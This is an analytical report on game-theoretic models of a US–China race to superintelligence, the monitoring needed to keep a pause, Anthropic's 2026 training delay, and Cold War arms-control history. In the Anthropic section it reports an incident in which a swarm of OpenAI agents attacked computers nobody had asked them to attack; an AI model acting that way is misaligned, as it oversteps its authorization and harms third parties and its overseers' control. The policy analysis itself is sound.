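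The 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that states care only about survival. Its author, a philosophy teacher, measures gains and losses against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. A 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to turn the race into a trust dilemma if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. These multiples are much larger than the 2.33 in the two-player example mostly because the starting point differs. With a 15% risk, the post's method requires a catastrophe about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The example gives the same ratio when measured from joint pausing, which is worth 0.5, because winning is then 0.5 better and a catastrophe at the threshold is 2.83 worse.

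The post responds to commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI. He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building superintelligence would be the same as using it if it is as dangerous as its critics fear. A country that holds back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheats. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe is well above 50%.

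*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is right that this doesn't follow, because how bad it is to lose doesn't affect whether a state would rather race alone or pause together. But it does affect how much a state must trust its rival before it risks pausing, and Ash's real worry is that a rival will build in secret. The paper accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

### Why close rivals cut corners

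The two-player example assumes a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe, but developers partly choose how much risk to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model that includes this choice.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

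Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by Δ. The follower could overtake by choosing a safety level Δ lower than the leader's, and its AI would then work with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. It will accept defeat only if the second figure is at least as large as the first, which requires s to be no more than Δ/e. So the leader wins, but its safety is only

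s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and the highest enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6.

The American lead of roughly four to eight months is hard to convert into a value of Δ, because Δ compares the lead with the time a team would save by dropping every precaution. Suppose the lead is six months and enmity is at its highest. If full precautions would take a year, Δ is 0.5 and the leader runs a 50% risk of disaster. If they would take three months, the leader can take all of them and still win. Nobody knows how long full precautions for superintelligence would take, so the same lead could be comfortable or dangerously small.

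Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can raise the risk. In their model, μ is the range over which capability varies, so a higher μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
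| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low, since it is probably behind. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak. If each team can see the other's capability, two strong teams will also take big risks when they are close. The third row is an exception, because seeing the rival's capability reduces the risk when enmity is moderate and capability matters little.

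Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With maximum enmity, μ at 2 and full information, it rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. This is a reason to be cautious about two-player models, since several American companies compete with one another as well as with China.

The finding about information is a problem for both deterrence and arms control, because both require governments to know more about each other's AI. A government that learned its rival was just behind might cut safety work. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, and their model does not include agreements.

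### What luck changes

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, and m, which the authors call decisiveness, measures how much a small advantage helps. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20.

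More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win them. If luck mostly determines the result, a state gains little by giving up safety. Decisiveness (m) also changes the effect of information. When m is high and the states are hostile, knowing the rival's position is dangerous, as in the earlier model. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information becomes safer than secrecy when m falls to about 6. Close rivals who know that luck will probably decide the race have less reason to be reckless, and a state that can see it is far behind may stop trying.

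The paper's example of this is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased spending and secrecy. The case shows how a race can intensify once success looks certain. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the scientists did calculate whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and found it improbable.

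AI may be becoming more decisive in this sense. If developers can predict performance from data and computing power, as many leaders of frontier labs expect, a government can be fairly confident that more chips will produce better models. The outcome of a project that still needs several unpredictable discoveries depends more on luck. People who expect superintelligence to arrive soon by known methods should therefore worry more about a race than people who think it needs new ideas, even if both groups consider the technology equally dangerous.

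A wide gap between the rivals can also be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead always lets the leader be more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* looks instead at when the country behind will deploy a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing country waits unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. On this analysis, following CNAS's advice to get as far ahead as possible could backfire if it also made China more hostile.

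### When only one side wants to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a moratorium on superintelligence directly. They describe the contest with four variables:

- **The capability gap (Δ):** how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage (W):** how much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything.
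- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how weakly capability determines who wins.

In the model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The four variables lead to one of four outcomes, which the paper calls worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both would pause if each were sure the other would too, but a joint race is also stable. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing assurances. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

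At parity, a state prefers a joint pause to racing alone once C reaches

W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1.

With W at 1 and almost no uncertainty, this gives the 2.33 of the two-player example. Other values for the variables move the boundaries a long way:

| Situation | Both race if C is below | Both pause without needing trust if C is above | Outcome in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust |
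| The same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Trust |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | Trust |
| Frontrunner ahead by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 | Subversion |

The last row, in which the frontrunner leads by 0.2, is the most relevant to a contest that the United States leads. The frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, and it is willing to pause at a lower C than the laggard is. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, Washington would want to slow down and Beijing would not, so an agreement would have to offer Beijing something more than safety.

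In the formulas, though, a pause looks more like careful development than a moratorium. With that same lead, a frontrunner that pauses while the laggard races still has a 62% chance of winning, which would be impossible if it had stopped work. The paper also describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formulas somebody always wins. σ is the inverse of the decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so it measures luck. The paper makes a reasonable case that states might choose caution out of self-interest, but a weaker one that they would stop entirely.

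Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, which would make a pause more attractive. Apart from polls, their evidence includes public warnings by researchers, the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the government safety institutes that followed. This shows that officials have heard the warnings, but founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

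### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two states are already racing towards AGI, and each has to decide whether to deploy first. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage that a catastrophe does to each state, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

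- for deploying first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for letting the rival deploy first, −(1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out. A state therefore deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But deployment is better than nobody having AGI only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Between these limits lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where states deploy although they expect to end up worse off than if neither had:

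I/π < V < (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If AGI is 85% likely to be safe, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 20, rational states rush into a bad bet when V is between about 1.2 and about 4.7. If the loss is 100, the upper limit rises to 18.8, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of V that leads to this.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the second payoff, which assumes that the rival will deploy if this state waits. D also cancels in the two-player example when the other state races. Tan says that the model covers a race already under way and that earlier work, such as RAND's, covers the choice before it starts. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, D no longer cancels, and the trust dilemma returns.

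This explains why the models give different forecasts about a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that falls short of catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, anything that makes governments more afraid of losing control makes a pause easier. Tan expects little change, because the accident would raise D, which has no effect on who deploys first. An accident could also change what each government expects the other to do, particularly if both reacted publicly, and that might matter more than its effect on their estimates of the damage.

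Fear can even speed up the race. If a state believes that its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities. Tan calls this the saviour premium and sees it in the public statements of American AI executives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people treat the risk of misalignment (AI pursuing the wrong goals) as an argument for racing. Both governments have this incentive if each thinks it is the more careful one, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

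Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. The first is for a regulator to make developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate. To fully align their incentives with the interests of both states, the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe. The second is for the winner to promise to share the prize. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 20 and the other figures are as above, the winner would have to give the loser about 43% of the value of AGI.

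Sharing would help in all of these models because it makes losing less terrible. But a country's promise to share after gaining a decisive advantage would be hard to believe, like any promise about how it would use that advantage. A promise to share profits from ordinary commercial AI, or to give a rival access before either side has such an advantage, would be easier to enforce but would achieve less.

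### Which assumptions matter most

In nearly every result, a smaller prize for the winner makes restraint easier, so doubts about whether AI can give a decisive advantage weaken the case that a race is inevitable. But the prize can be different for a country's leaders than for the country. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that a leader might see rapid progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever.

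Parity is the most dangerous position in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it also gives both states similar reasons to agree to a joint pause. A clear lead gives the frontrunner room to be careful but may leave the laggard with the stronger reason to gamble. Whether America's current position counts as parity depends on the measure, since its lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models.

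The perceived cost of catastrophe matters little unless a state thinks its rival might hold back. The two governments may also perceive the risk differently, and one unworried government is enough to start a race that the other doesn't want. Suppose that C is 4 for both states in the two-player example, but Washington puts the risk at 5% and Beijing puts it at 20%. Washington prefers to race even if Beijing pauses. Beijing would prefer a joint pause, but it sees that Washington will race and so does better by racing too.

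These models can't show which game the two countries are playing, because the inputs are judgments. In the two-player example, pausing becomes the better reply when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 0.5/p − 1, where p is the risk of catastrophe. That threshold is 9 for a risk of 5%, 2.33 for 15% and 0.67 for 30%. Experts' estimates of the risk span a wider range than 5% to 30%, and nobody has a good way to measure how many times worse extinction is than defeat. An author who already favours racing or pausing can easily find defensible numbers to support it.

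The models also treat each country as a single rational player, although American companies, presidents and agencies want different things. Most of the models leave out war too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued that the United States should race, for apparently assuming that it could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. If the country that is behind can attack, racing while the other country pauses is worth less than these models suggest. But a pause could still break down if the country that is behind attacked because it feared the leader was cheating.

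Most of these games also consist of a single decision, whereas governments would have to choose again every month, with new information and better models. Abraham and colleagues made a repeated version, in which countries keep earning money from ordinary AI until someone develops AGI. Cooperation is easier in this version if countries earn a lot while developing AI carefully and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. If both governments came to believe that AGI was a few months away, those earnings would matter little, and the temptation to race would be close to that in the one-shot game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that accumulate as AI advances, which could give states a growing reason to cooperate. The temptation to break a pause and the fear of what would follow may therefore both grow as AI advances, and a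 model of a single decision can't show which would grow faster.

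## How long a pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long a pause could last if Washington and Beijing agreed to stop improving their best models. Gan finds that the agreement gets harder to keep even if neither country cheats, because both keep adding chips while their models stay the same. A secret project that starts in the second year of a pause has far more computing power than one that starts on the first day, so it needs less time to overtake the other side.

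That shortens the response window, which is the time a country has to act after its rival secretly breaks an agreement.

### How a follower catches up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. It starts when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The follower begins six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and through spillover from the leader, so its speed is

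dF_B/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ(F − F_B).

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as the follower adds chips. The parameter φ measures how much the research speeds up further as better AI helps with the work. The second term is spillover, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month (10.6% in the base case) and stops if the follower takes the lead.

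If the leader halts and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months,

where G is the gap when the leader halts. Suppose the follower has been keeping pace, making one month's worth of progress each month, with 0.2 coming from its own research and 0.8 from spillover. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. After six months it still has 1.9 months' worth of progress to make up, and it is moving at less than half its old speed. Closing that last stretch takes another six months. So a six-month lead gives a halted leader about 12 months before the follower draws level.

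In the full model, where research speeds up over time, spillover has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress to give the same 12-month catch-up time. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated it from a six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With constant research speeds, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag 58%. The 12 months is therefore a forecaster's judgment, and the model can't confirm it because Gan chose the spillover share to fit it.

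### When a pause is worth its cost

The agreement in the base case is a 36-month pause during which both countries continue safety research. At each review date, each government either keeps to the pause or secretly resumes development. Gan assigns these values to the possible results:

| What happens | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
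| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, the other country might discover cheating within the response window. It then restarts its own programme, and both get the 1.0 they would get from racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

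How much monitoring this takes depends on the window. If inspectors would make m discoveries a month on average while a rival was cheating, the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times m. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both requirements can be met only if

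0.383/w ≤ 0.056,

which means that the window must be at least 6.89 months. In general, cooperation is possible only if enough monitoring to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months. Enough monitoring to deter cheating then lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, which is still well above what it would get from racing. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and lower each country's payoff by more than three times what it gains from the pause, so governments that wanted to be nearly certain of catching a cheat would not sign this agreement.

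The calculation also assumes that governments are tempted to cheat. In a trust dilemma, they would need monitoring only to reassure each other.

### Why time runs out

Compute doubles every six months in the base case. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower's capacity for its own research doubles every year. After two years of a pause, a secret project could do its own research four times as fast as at the start, although the visible gap between the two countries' models would be the same.

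The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year, 7.1 after 18 months and 5.7 after two years. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, just over halfway through the planned pause. By month 24, each country would lose 1.8 from enough monitoring to deter cheating, more than the 1.5 it gains. Inspectors could still do that much monitoring, but neither government would want it.

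| Case | Shortest workable window (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.4 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | 13.8 | Fails from the start |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 8.9 | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 | Month 10.9 |

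Safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Both countries will then pay more for monitoring and have less reason to cheat, so the pause lasts longer. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost until its planned end. By month 31.8, a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart, and the game no longer applies.

Gan also suggests an earlier restart or a detection standard that tightens over time. Detecting a secret project within ten months would be soon enough if the project began on the first day of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

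A more direct remedy would be for both countries to freeze their stocks of chips. In the model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze would keep it open. That would be a much bigger sacrifice than halting research on better models, since the same chips serve ordinary customers. But an agreement that lets both sides keep building data centres becomes steadily harder to police.

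### Why closer rivals have less time

A follower that does most of its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches a halted leader, the way a follower that depends on copying does. If it has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months even with no spillover, because it has more compute than the leader had when doing the same research. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the base case, and no agreement is possible at the base cost of monitoring. At half that cost a pause could begin, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about five months.

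This matters for the United States and China because the follower in Gan's base case is very weak. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow under the square-root rule. Kahl estimates that China has about a seventh of America's computing power, which under the same rule would put Chinese research at about 38% of the American pace. In Gan's model, cooperation ends at month 8.0 for a follower at 27% of the leader's pace and at month 2.5 for one at 42%, so with China as the follower it would end somewhere between those months.

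This comparison is rough because Gan's leader and follower are generic, and national totals include many chips that frontier developers don't use. Still, 18.9 months looks optimistic for the US and China.

If the two countries have equally good models, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. How long a pause can last then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If six months' worth of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation is never possible at the base cost. If it takes 12 months' worth, the pause can last until month 12.4. So anyone who doubts that a lead in AI would decide the contest also has reason to think a pause could last longer.

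Parity may make a pause easier to agree on, as one-shot race models suggest, but in Gan's model it also makes the pause harder to keep. Chip controls slow the follower's research and better security at American laboratories reduces spillover, so both should lengthen the response window. In the model, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving spillover lengthens it to 14.9. But Beijing may be reluctant to sign an agreement that works better the further behind China stays.

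### How much weight the dates can bear

The values for the four outcomes are invented. Gan says no evidence guides the two most important inputs, which are how much a government values its country's survival and how much it values control over the other side. Small changes in the assumptions can change the result a lot. For example, the base case assumes that each country would get half the control after a race. If the leader expected 60% instead, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would end at month 2.9.

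The risk figures are just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project's scenario gives full-speed development a 75% chance of catastrophe, and Gan's simulation of two countries racing raises that to 80%. But the game that produces the 18.9 months uses lower risks of 40% for a race and 10% for a joint pause. With the scenario's risks, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead. Its threat to restart isn't credible until about six months of safety research have made a race safer, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so much less that cooperation ends almost immediately. Both the higher-risk and lower-risk scenarios therefore give a shorter pause than the base case.

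The model is too pessimistic because it assumes the follower has won once it passes the leader's frozen AI models. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes them, but then has nothing left to copy and slows down. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

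The model includes the resources needed for monitoring but not the security risk of being inspected. Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is idle may also learn where it is vulnerable or how its owner trains models. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors in the model also never raise false alarms. Even when the condition for cooperation holds, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two governments that could maintain a pause might never start one.

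The finding that countries have less time to respond as a pause goes on is more reliable than the dates. In every variation on the rivals' strength and stakes, any country that had time to respond at the start had less by month 24. Governments that negotiate a pause should expect to spend more on monitoring each year, or to end the pause sooner than they would like.

### Slowing down alone

A leader could also pause without an agreement. In Gan's base case, it can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes, though this uses up its entire lead. If it spends the time on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% under a joint pause of the same length. But this assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If both countries continue until they finish, the risk is 94% after the one-sided pause, compared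 with 99% in a race.

A leader loses less of its lead by slowing down than by stopping. The follower never overtakes if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the base case is only 13% of the leader's full speed. But the gap still shrinks, leaving less time to respond if something goes wrong.

The form of the slowdown also matters. Gan tests a rule that makes a laboratory do its research with models that are some months old. This cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 68% but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is very powerful and the follower can catch up. Limiting research to 5% of compute throughout, and giving 25% to safety, lowers the global risk to 41%.

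### Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They warned that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

On 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

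In September, Amodei had set out the reasons for going slower in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His main worry was that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He also worried about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

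According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If they came through safely, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), keeps this position. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he still wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

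These aims are hard to reconcile. An American lead of roughly four to eight months is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants, so by his own rule the United States can't gain that much time alone. China would also have to slow down, either by agreement or because it lacked chips. Gan's model allows a somewhat longer pause, with a six-month lead permitting a 12-month halt, but that is only the low end of Amodei's range and would use up the entire lead.

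Anthropic's six-week delay is far below these limits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is delayed. The delay may still matter commercially to Anthropic, but it barely reduces the United States' lead over China and gives the world almost no extra time.

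Anthropic's other experiment, which may do more, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into improving future models. Lifland estimates that doing this for each such model until AI surpasses top experts would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

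In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers lose little because they keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The agreement between the two estimates isn't strong confirmation, since both use the AI Futures Project's model.

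Like the rule that raised global risk in Gan's simulation, a waiting period makes researchers use older models. Gan's rule imposes a lag of months, so the result is weak evidence about a 14-day wait. It would be more relevant if regulators kept lengthening the wait for American companies while Chinese companies kept racing.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14 days to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more welcoming, partly because Anthropic will get practice at holding a model back. Lifland still thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead.

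Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If Beijing insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, going as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up some of the lead that gives the United States time to respond if China cheats on a later agreement. A pause of a month or two would probably leave enough of that lead, but one that lasted through a year of talks could leave none by the time Washington signed.

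## What earlier arms rivalries show

The United States and the Soviet Union had no agreed limits on the size of their nuclear forces until 1972. By then they had been rivals for more than 25 years without going to war with each other. This is the best historical evidence that a balance of power can hold without agreed rules, although the two countries came close to nuclear war in those years.

### The American monopoly

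From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb. It proposed giving up this monopoly and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear plants and inspect for secret weapons work. The authority would also do advanced research, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognize a threat.

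Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it much tougher. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, Baruch insisted that violations bring "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its own bombs only once the system was in place. Moscow's counterproposal put disarmament first and controls afterwards (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*), so each government wanted the other to take the first risk.

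Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council.

A gentler plan might have failed too. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But he also wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, so the proposal may have been mostly for show. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

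The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find it significant that such a radical scheme won broad support. Moscow objected that the plan would make the American advantage permanent. An AI agreement that froze the current American lead would probably meet the same objection.

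### Cuba and the hotline

By 1962 both the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy cities, but the United States had about eight times as many warheads, and Soviet long-range forces were small and vulnerable to attack. Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for this weakness.

Neither leader wanted war in the crisis that followed, but neither fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval. The same day, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one man on board, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down, though historians dispute the details.

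During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* links directly to the crisis. Moscow had proposed safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954, according to the history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline, but the two governments did not agree on even a direct telegraph line until nine years later, after the crisis.

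The hotline made it easier to clear up misunderstandings but did not limit weapons. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is similar in this respect. Binding limits followed in August 1963, when the Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes, because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

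### The treaties of 1972

In 1964 Washington proposed freezing the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check. Moscow refused to admit inspectors, and American officials privately concluded that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos from space, which made a deal possible without inspectors.

That May, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors, later 100, so neither could build a shield that would tempt the other to add missiles. The Interim Agreement barred new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped submarine-launched missiles for five years. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites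 or hide weapons from them. Neither country could have guaranteed on its own that it would be able to keep monitoring the other.

The Interim Agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads. The United States was already fitting several warheads to each missile, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) points out, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. Competition moved from launchers to warheads, and satellites could count only the launchers. A limit on AI chips could similarly push developers to put more effort into improving their algorithms.

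The American and Soviet governments had several reasons to sign arms control treaties. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration wanted disarmament, stability and military advantage all at once from the ABM Treaty. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) describes arms control as also protecting American and Soviet dominance from challenges that might have led to war. The treaties therefore don't prove that the balance would have failed without them. They came when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, and they mostly made an existing balance cheaper and more predictable.

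### Retaliation, rules or luck?

Many strategists believe that the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace because each could retaliate even after being attacked first, so neither had anything to gain by starting a war. The timing gives this view considerable support. Peace lasted for decades before arms control treaties limited anything important, and the worst crisis came while the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate was still doubtful.

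Others give more credit to luck and to later rules. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) attributes America's survival to diplomatic and military decisions and "a good deal of luck", and argues that verified agreements reduced the risk of nuclear use. Luck mattered even after both sides had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Neither treaties nor submarines prevented the error, although a country whose submarines will survive an attack has less reason to fire on a warning.

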